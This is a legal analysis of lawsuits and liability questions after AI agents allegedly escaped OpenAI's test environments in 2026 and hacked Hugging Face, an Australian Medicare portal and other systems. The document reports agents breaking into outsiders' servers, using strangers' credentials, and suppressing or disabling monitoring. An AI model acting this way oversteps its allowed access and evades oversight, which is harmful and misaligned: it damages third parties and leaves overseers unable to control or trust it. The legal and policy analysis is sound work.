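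The main authority on standing is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients outside its network. Its staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting officials. The lower courts threw the case out, but California's Supreme Court revived it. The court reasoned that staff time is valuable to an organisation, and that time spent fighting an unfair practice is no longer available for other work. An organisation can have standing if it spends resources to counter a threat to a genuine mission that existed before the dispute. Money or time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

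LASST can show that it worked on AI law before the break-in. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page updated on 7 July, records that LASST had filed a brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, defending a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after that update. LASST spent fewer hours than the doctors' association, but that should not matter because California courts accept even a very small loss.

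OpenAI has two reasonable objections. First, LASST is a legal advocacy group, so its work on briefings about the break-in may overlap with its preparation for the lawsuit, and it would need records that separate the two. Second, Aetna's policy directly affected the doctors the association existed to serve, whereas OpenAI's agents did nothing to LASST or, as far as is known, to anyone it represents. If educating people about the incident is enough, any group concerned with AI safety could sue over any escape it chose to publicise.

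That would be a broad result, but *Aetna* could support it. The court focused on whether the practice threatened the organisation's mission, and an AI system hacking strangers is a fairly clear threat to a mission of making technology safe. LASST probably has enough to survive an early challenge. Its time records are more likely to cause problems later in the case.

Section 1714.46 covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, while LASST lost staff time because it decided to respond. OpenAI could argue that the statute does not apply because the AI did not cause LASST's harm. LASST would say that its response was a foreseeable result of the break-in.

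Suing in state court helps LASST. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by paying for research and advocacy against a policy it opposes. LASST would probably have lacked standing under that rule, which comes from the federal Constitution and does not bind California's courts.

### The order LASST wants

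Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction or the return of money or property the defendant took from them, but not damages. LASST asks for injunctions and its legal fees. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or "through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use". Others would forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, including knowingly using an unfair practice that threatens serious harm to the public. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November ask for much more under the same law, Hindustan Times reported.

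To get an injunction, LASST must show that the conduct is likely to happen again. Its complaint lists other incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems (a service that distributes software packages) and intrusions into Australian government websites. OpenAI can reply that it has strengthened its controls since these incidents.

The wording of the proposed order may be a bigger problem. If it forbids only knowing access, OpenAI would not violate it when its agents escaped unnoticed, as OpenAI says happened in July. Courts are also reluctant to issue orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law. An order requiring hacking tests to run with no internet connection would be easier to enforce and would protect outsiders better. But it would require a judge to make engineering decisions, and LASST would have to persuade the court that it was necessary. Whitmer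 hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the break-in "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". He did not say which part of the claim OpenAI disputes.

No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026. A defendant in OpenAI's position would normally begin with a demurrer, a request to dismiss the case because the complaint would fail even if all its allegations were true. LASST would not have to prove at that stage that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access, because the judge would assume its properly pleaded facts are true. If the case survives, LASST could demand OpenAI's internal messages from May, June and July, which could also help Hugging Face with a claim of its own under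 section 502.

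## California v. OpenAI and the public nuisance claim

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first that a state has filed specifically over the cyberattacks. LASST must show that the July break-in cost it money or property before a court will decide the rest of its case. Bonta does not have to show such a loss, because the Unfair Competition Law lets him sue on the public's behalf.

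Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. English judges first used the idea against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers, and it has stayed broad enough for states to try to apply it to new problems. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, was less useful to Bonta. KQED reports that it requires developers to report safety incidents to the state only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July.

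### What the state says OpenAI knew

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act deceptively and destructively to finish a task. The company allegedly removed protections on purpose while testing these models, then, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

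To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, the state will have to prove that the company ignored warning signs rather than missed them. OpenAI's own account includes examples of both, since staff let the June evaluation continue after an alert, while more senior people misread the agents' message board.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The public knew of only 27 such incidents, so some outsiders may have legal claims they don't know about.

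OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself, and they are not all confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An agent that broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or used an outside chatbot without permission, may count as a loss of control even if it harmed no outsider. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

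Before suing, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) treats this alleged obstruction as a main part of the case. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in October that the company had notified affected organisations. If so, the undisclosed incidents either affected no outsiders or affected only outsiders whom OpenAI told privately, but confirming this would require the full list of incidents.

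### The alleged misstatements about safety

The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "fraudulent" practices by misleadingly assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. Headwaters Wire reports a related allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

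This may be the state's easiest claim to prove. "Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary fraud. Bonta must show that the statements were likely to deceive members of the public, but he doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on them. He can also use later disclosures. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A promise of constant oversight could have been misleading even if OpenAI believed it at the time.

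OpenAI will probably argue that describing its goals, or saying that it takes security seriously, is not a promise that no agent will ever get out. A judge would have to read the exact wording of each statement to assess that argument. OpenAI could also argue that a person choosing a chatbot subscription does not much care how the company isolates its research models. That argument seems weaker now than it would have been before July.

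Winning on misstatements would do little for Hugging Face, because the agents would have broken into its servers whatever OpenAI had told the public.

### OpenAI's reply that the state singled it out

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

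The factual part of this reply is fair, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outsiders' systems during tests in 2026. According to CyberScoop, evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The argument that other laboratories do the same is a weak legal defence. Others' misconduct does not excuse a defendant's own, and a state can choose whom to sue first. A court might also distinguish OpenAI from its competitors because it ran its own test, while the other companies' intrusions mostly came from environments that Irregular had built, and because hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a single attack. The argument may have more effect on the remedy. If every laboratory runs similar tests, an order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the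 danger in place, and a judge might think that lawmakers should set the rules for everyone.

### What makes something a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health, or that obstructs the free use of property and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or a considerable number of people at the same time. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs in San Jose, California's Supreme Court explained that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable.

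The state must then connect the nuisance to the defendant, which some earlier plaintiffs failed to do. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), a California appeals court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers because too little evidence linked their sales practices to the guns that criminals used. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so Bonta does not face the same gap in evidence.

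The most useful precedent for him is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, even though the companies knew it was dangerous. A trial judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard. The appeals court upheld their liability but limited it to homes built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

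*ConAgra* helps Bonta with the problem LASST has in proving knowledge. The court asked whether the companies knew about the hazard when they promoted the paint, not whether they knew that a particular child was eating flakes of it. By the same reasoning, Bonta could try to show that OpenAI knew its tests endangered other people's computers, without showing that anyone there knew about the attack while it was happening. The warning signs from May and June are good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

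### Which public right is at stake

Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its servers is a private right. The Restatement of Torts illustrates the difference between private and public rights with a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if it closes a public bathing beach, but not merely because it stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land.

The lead companies made a similar argument in *ConAgra*, since the paint was on the walls of private homes. The court answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that widespread lead exposure threatened the public's right to it. Bonta can argue that the internet is now such a resource. His complaint refers to everyone who relies on connected computers, and the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the public must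 "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the drug company to pay $465 million towards the cost of the opioid crisis, on the theory that its misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to one. It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer has no control over the product after selling it, and that the company could face liability forever. The court thought public nuisance law should cover discrete, local problems and lawmakers should deal with the rest.

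The Oklahoma decision does not bind a California court, and only part of its reasoning helps OpenAI. OpenAI had not sold the research model and ran it on its own systems, so it had the control that the drug company lacked. It can also end the alleged nuisance by changing how it runs tests, so perpetual liability is less of a concern. In these respects, an escape is more like a factory leaking fumes than a company selling a medicine.

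The Oklahoma judges, however, gave OpenAI its best argument on the public right when they said that such a right is more than a large number of private rights added together. OpenAI could describe the incidents as separate intrusions, each with its own victim and possible lawsuit. A court that followed *ConAgra* would probably let Bonta's claim go forward, but break-ins at a handful of organisations are far less widespread than lead paint in a great many homes. Bonta would do better to rely on the danger to everyone whose computers the agents could have reached.

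### Whether a risk without widespread harm is enough

A danger can be a nuisance before it hurts anyone. Courts have long treated storing explosives in the middle of a city as a nuisance. The fund in *ConAgra* also covered homes where no child had yet been poisoned. But California courts usually want proof that future harm is probable before they stop a threatened nuisance, and in *ConAgra* the link between lead paint and sick children was very well established.

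Bonta therefore needs evidence about how often escapes happen and how much harm they could do. The figure of 80 is a start, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what the agents did each time. The system would seem broken if the 80 failures came from a thousand runs, but it might seem fairly good if they came from many millions. Even then, a single failure could do serious harm.

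The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This is a prediction about models more capable than those on the market. A judge could treat it as a reason to act quickly, but past break-ins are better evidence for an order because the parties can examine what went wrong and whether OpenAI has fixed it.

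The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents, "more isolated" test environments and quicker intervention. In response, the state can cite the alleged escape on 20 September, two months after the attack became public. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. Six days is a short time to rebuild a test environment, though OpenAI may have started the work earlier.

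### How a court would weigh the value of testing

An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct that caused it. OpenAI uses its hacking tests to choose safeguards for the models it releases, so a court that weighed the harm against the value of all this testing might well side with the company.

According to IBTimes UK, the state instead weighs the danger to outsiders against the value of unsafe testing alone. Suppose that a year of hacking tests is worth $100 million to the public and causes $10 million of expected harm to outsiders, and that a sealed network costing $2 million would reduce that harm to $1 million. Testing without the network saves $2 million but adds $9 million of expected harm, so the unsafe part of the testing is unreasonable even though the programme as a whole is valuable.

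The state's comparison is better because unsafe tests and no tests are not the only options. It also makes the dispute similar to the argument about precautions in a negligence claim. OpenAI could answer that sealing the network completely would make the tests less realistic or slower, and that the lost information is also a drawback. Engineers would have to testify about how large that loss would be.

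### What a state can obtain that a victim cannot

A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them a special injury, different from what the rest of the public suffered. Bonta does not have to show a special injury. He was also able to demand documents before filing a lawsuit, whereas a victim normally has to sue first.

Bonta would have an advantage over Hugging Face if he asked for an injunction before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if a public body is reasonably likely to win and a statute specifically authorises the injunction. The Unfair Competition Law authorises such injunctions. Hugging Face would have to prove, without that presumption, that the balance of harms favoured an injunction.

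The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices, a remedy called disgorgement that private claimants cannot get under the same law. It is unclear what profit OpenAI made from a research model it never sold. The state might point to commercial models that benefited from the research, but it would be hard to work out how much of their revenue came from the unsafe part.

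Abatement means removing a nuisance. In a state's nuisance case, it does not compensate anyone for past harm, and the *ConAgra* court upheld the fund because it would pay to prevent future poisoning. A similar fund after an escape might pay for finding malicious code agents had left in other people's systems or replacing passwords they had published. It would not reimburse Hugging Face for machines it had already rebuilt. No public account of the suit mentions such a fund, but outsiders with unfinished repairs would benefit from one.

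Hugging Face might have its own nuisance claim, since a break-in is clearly a special injury. Such a claim could help it recover purely financial losses, which courts have sometimes allowed after a public nuisance, as when pollution of public waters deprives commercial fishermen of their catch. Nobody knows whether a California court would extend that reasoning to servers.

A victim could benefit indirectly if the state won at trial. California courts can stop a defendant from relitigating an issue it has already contested and lost, even when the new claimant was not part of the first case. If a court found that OpenAI's tests were unreasonably dangerous and caused the attack, Hugging Face might be able to rely on those findings. It would have no such findings to rely on if OpenAI settled without admitting anything.

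### How much the penalties could come to

The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. This is the legal maximum, and a judge can set a lower sum based on factors such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counts as one violation, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant (80 × $2,500), or $400,000 for the two named defendants. The total could also be lower because incidents in which an agent never left OpenAI's own systems may not have violated any law.

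The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. A court could count each agent or each action, and the attack on Hugging Face alone involved about 700 agents and 17,600 actions. Courts can also count the people a company misled or the misleading communications it sent. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge in that case had counted the company's communications. The number of people in the last row of the table is invented.

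| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75m |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $44m |
| Each person misled about safety | 100,000 | $250m |

Counting every action in the attack seems artificial, since one break-in can involve thousands of small commands. Earlier cases give more support to counting misled people, but the state would first have to prove that the statements were misleading and estimate how many people they reached. Unless a court accepts such a count, the penalties will hardly matter to OpenAI, and an injunction changing how it tests models would matter far more.

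Mint reports that Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. The order would need to define "safely" through rules an engineer could follow, such as a ban on any route from a hacking test to the internet, or a duty to stop a run within minutes of an alert.

### The nonprofits' suit and Florida's request

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other developers. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they want the court to halt further development of the most advanced models.

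The nonprofits face a harder task than Bonta does. As private claimants, they must pass the same standing test as LASST, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The order they want is also much broader than the incidents that support it. A judge who found that laboratories had tested models carelessly would normally order them to test more carefully. To justify a halt, the nonprofits would have to show that no practical safeguard could make development safe enough, and that a court rather than a legislature should make that decision.

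Florida's request lies between the two. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, a month before the break-in, mainly over harm to chatbot users. In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Under this order, OpenAI could continue development but could no longer decide alone whether its precautions were adequate.

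Florida's difficulty is that its request goes well beyond its original case. The Florida Attorney General's complaint asks the court to end certain practices "in the State of Florida" and to abate a public nuisance. Courts usually grant temporary orders only against conduct that the complaint covers, and OpenAI could object that this complaint does not cover testing unreleased models in California. Florida could amend its complaint to meet the objection. It can also seek a larger penalty. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

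By early December, no ruling was publicly known in any of the three cases. Reuters reported on Bonta's 22 November newsletter, in which he accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", but mentioned no new step in court. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer to the state was not due before mid-December.

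## The Australian Medicare intrusion and European product liability

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A victim outside the United States has to work out where to sue and which country's law applies, as well as whether anyone was careless.

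### What the agent reached and when OpenAI said so

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company says its models are meant to answer such questions from published statistics.

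Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) notes that the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records.

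OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email, and he announced the intrusion on 24 September.

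Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and conceded that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it knows only part of what happened. Kwon said the company had told the New South Wales government about a newer hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

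### What the agency and patients could claim

Services Australia's most likely claim is negligence. Its elements resemble those in California, but Australian judges are more willing to compensate purely financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm. The disease did not reach the neighbouring growers' land, but they lost their export market because another state banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak. Australia's High Court held that the company owed the growers a duty of care. It considered whether the company should have known of the risk to them, whether they belonged to a limited group, and whether they could have protected themselves.

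The agency has a strong case on the second point because it controlled the server the agent entered. Its case is weaker on the third because an agency can secure its own website, and this portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI would also have a better argument about foreseeability here than in the Hugging Face incident, because it was not running a hacking test with its filters off, and a question about spending on skin medicines does not obviously invite a break-in. However, by 26 May its agents had already used strangers' access keys without permission, so it had some reason to watch what they did on other people's websites.

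The damages would probably be small. The government called the impact "relatively minor". Its costs would be mainly for investigation and repair, and nobody has published a figure.

Patients appear to have no claim, because the agent seems to have reached no information about them. If it had opened their records, they could have sued under the statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy that Australia introduced in June 2025. The tort does not require proof of financial loss, but the invasion must be intentional or reckless, not merely careless. Patients would therefore need evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, much as LASST does in California. Only individuals can sue under this tort, so the agency could not use it.

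HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on that, and the same article says the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Whether late notice is a separate wrong

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that it was up to them whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's data-breach rules require an organisation that holds personal information to report a serious leak of it, so they apply to the organisation that suffers an intrusion, not to the developer whose agent intrudes. California's breach notification statute has the same gap.

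Negligence law might fill this gap. People generally don't have to warn strangers of danger, but courts often make an exception for someone who created the danger, even innocently. The victim would still have to show that the delay in warning caused a separate loss.

Suppose an AI agent leaves an agency's passwords on a public website, and cleaning up will cost the agency A$300,000 whenever it finds out. The developer discovers the leak on 12 August but tells nobody until 10 September. On 1 September, a criminal uses the passwords to do A$1 million of damage. The late notice caused the A$1 million loss, because the agency could have changed its passwords in August, but it did not cause the A$300,000 cleanup cost. Services Australia has reported no second intrusion of this kind, so it would probably recover nothing for the delay alone.

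An inaccurate notice can also cause harm. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. An agency that trusted the email and kept its old passwords might have a claim for negligent misstatement if someone then used those passwords. There is no sign that this happened in Australia.

Delay can also use up the time a patient has to sue. A patient normally has to bring the privacy claim within one year of learning about the invasion or three years of the invasion, whichever comes first, although a court can extend the limit. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so some victims may lose months before they learn they have a claim.

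On 10 November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties and to introduce a bill next year. Mandatory reporting to the government would have informed the victim in this case only because the victim was part of the government. Informing a private company would require a duty to notify victims directly.

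Another recommendation is legal protection for developers that disclose incidents. This could encourage early reports, but victims would be worse off if it also kept those reports out of their lawsuits. The review also proposes exploring a criminal offence for cases where a model does harm after its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone knew about the intrusion, which is the hardest thing to prove under California's hacking statute. However, a conviction would not in itself compensate victims.

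### Where the agency could sue and under which law

Services Australia could sue OpenAI in Australia, because Australian courts can hear claims against foreign companies over damage suffered there. A court may decline only if it is a clearly inappropriate place for the case, which is hard to argue when the break-in was at an Australian government portal.

The court would then apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, a rule the High Court adopted for foreign torts in *Régie Nationale des Usines Renault v Zhang* (2002). That place is debatable when an AI agent acts across borders. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), an accountant in Missouri allegedly gave careless tax advice that harmed an Australian business, and the High Court located the wrong in Missouri, where he had done the work. OpenAI could argue that any carelessness occurred in California, where the law on financial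 loss is more favourable to it. The agency could cite *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), which held that an online article defames someone where people read it, not where the publisher keeps its servers. If the agency's server was in Australia, Australian law seems the better answer, because the AI agent's commands took effect there.

For the claim about late notice, it is easier to determine where the wrong occurred. *Distillers v Thompson* (1971) concerned a child in New South Wales whose mother had taken thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, without a warning from its English manufacturer. The judges held that the failure to warn occurred in New South Wales, where the mother should have received the warning. A court might therefore apply Australian law to OpenAI's delay even if it applied California law to how the company ran the model.

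The agency could also sue in California, where OpenAI is based. When two governments' laws conflict, California judges apply the law of the government whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied, and the result is hard to predict. If the agency won damages in Australia instead, it could still seek to collect them in California, where courts generally enforce foreign judgments for damages. The California statute on such judgments excludes fines and penalties, so the planned Australian regulator might have to collect those from OpenAI's assets in Australia.

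### Where negligence law may need adapting

Singapore's negligence law has the same English roots as Australia's. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, reports the conclusions of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community whom IMDA brought together between March and May. Most thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents but might need some adaptation. They mainly discussed agents used by businesses and consumers. A case in which a developer runs its own model is simpler in one respect. The group worried about dividing blame among model makers, toolmakers, deployers and users, but OpenAI filled most of those roles itself.

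The group disagreed about foreseeability, although a defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm. In one example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. Its owner might not expect theft but would expect that the agent could lose people money, and some members thought this was enough. The type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it happens. For the Medicare portal, unauthorised access to a website is a plausible type of harm, and getting past a particular block is the manner.

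Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so developers should count as having foreseen and accepted that risk. This argument goes too far if it makes every possible harm foreseeable, because foreseeability would then no longer limit liability. It is more persuasive as a reason to require better monitoring of agents that can act on outside computers.

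The group also considered what a company knows when its software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades because he had not known of the mistake. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, but if a court applied it to agents, a developer could escape any claim requiring knowledge whenever its model did something nobody had planned. IMDA notes this danger but recommends no solution.

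Some members were also concerned about proof. They thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find what went wrong inside a model, since the cause may lie in its training data. Others replied that courts had handled complicated evidence before. An outsider may not need to find the flaw if it can prove that the developer supervised the model badly.

The group left open who should pay when everyone has taken reasonable precautions and an agent still does harm. Under negligence law, the victim would bear that loss. The group discussed a form of strict liability in which one party would compensate the victim first and could then recover the money from whoever was at fault, but members feared that this would create open-ended liability and give others less reason to be careful.

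### Whether Europe's new directive covers an internal model

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon make claims over defective software easier. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it cannot cover the intrusions of June and July.

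The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A model that never leaves its developer has not been placed on the market.

An AI model that nobody had placed on the market may still have been "put into service", which means first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The EU Product Liability Directive's definition of a manufacturer also expressly includes someone who develops a product for their own use. American product liability generally depends on commercial supply, so the Directive could cover some internal deployment that American law does not.

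Location is the main difficulty. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased model to write the company's software, OpenAI would probably have put it into service in the EU. If engineers in California tested a research model in an American data centre and it broke into a server in Paris, the claimant would have to argue that the break-in was itself a "use" in the EU. That is a strained reading, because the developer was using the model in America and did not want it in Paris. OpenAI might add that testing a research prototype is not a commercial activity, although a company that tests models to decide how to sell them would struggle to argue this. The manufacturer has to prove that it did not put the product into service, so a court that is unsure should decide for the claimant.

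### Who may claim and for what

Only injured individuals and those who take over their rights, such as heirs or insurers, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The table assumes that the escaped model qualifies as a product and was defective.

| Victim and loss | Covered? |
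|---|---|
| A patient injured when a model shuts down hospital equipment | Yes |
| A person who develops a recognised psychiatric illness | Yes |
| A person whose family photographs a model erases | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| A person whose medical records a model only copies | No, because a breach of privacy alone does not count |
| A freelance designer whose client files a model erases | No, because the data were for professional use |
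| A company that must investigate an intrusion and rebuild its servers | No, because the claimant is a company |

A company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not use the Directive, even against a model sold all over Europe, and neither could Services Australia. The Hugging Face user whose private file the agents downloaded could not use it either, unless the agents had damaged the file. People whose personal data a model copied might have a claim under European data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

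The Directive makes it easier for the people it does cover to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal to treat a model's misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness, except that a European claimant would not need to prove carelessness.

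### The withdrawn directive and national fault law

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped companies as well as individuals, but only in claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined by uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did, if the link was reasonably likely and the claimant had proved the fault.

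A European company in Hugging Face's position would have gained most from that presumption. Under the proposal, OpenAI might have had to prove that more care would not have prevented the escape, instead of the victim having to prove that it would. The disclosure rule would have helped less, because a research model under test is unlikely to count as high-risk. The proposal also would not have created a new right to recover financial loss.

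Without it, European companies have to rely on each country's law of fault. The EU's Rome II Regulation normally selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the developer was careless in another country, so the result can depend on which country the server is in.

The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, including financial loss that is certain and direct. A company in France could seek the cost of investigating an intrusion without showing that anything broke. The German Civil Code protects specific interests, including health and property, and generally excludes purely financial loss. A German company could recover if the agent erased data, because German courts have treated erasure as damage to the disk that stored the data. If the agent only copied files, the company might try to rely on Germany's criminal law against data theft,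 but that offence requires intent.

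## A developer's own use compared with customer misuse

The European Commission's abandoned directive would have made it easier to sue AI developers. Several recent proposals in the United States would make it harder by shielding developers from some claims over what their models do. If such a shield covered escapes, it could block claims from outsiders harmed by an escaped model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a shield that would not cover escapes. It would protect developers from claims over customer misuse but leave them liable for harm from their own use of their models.

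### How Ball's shield would work

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these organisations, which would audit it every year. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care.

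The commission could also revoke a careless certifier's licence. Every developer relying on that certifier would then lose its protection, including developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball admits this is a blunt measure, but he wants to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

His shield covers only tort claims, so claims under consumer protection statutes could continue. California could still sue a certified developer for misleading the public about safety, even if a customer's misuse caused the harm.

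Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform on which most other activity will depend, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks the law protects such companies because people can misuse a platform in too many ways for tort litigation to handle. He sees a bigger problem with AI, because negligence depends on what a company could foresee, and intelligence can contribute to almost any wrong. He imagines a world of apes where one person finds a spring that gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks from it. If that person had to pay for everything the drinkers later did with their minds, he argues, nobody would keep selling the water for long.

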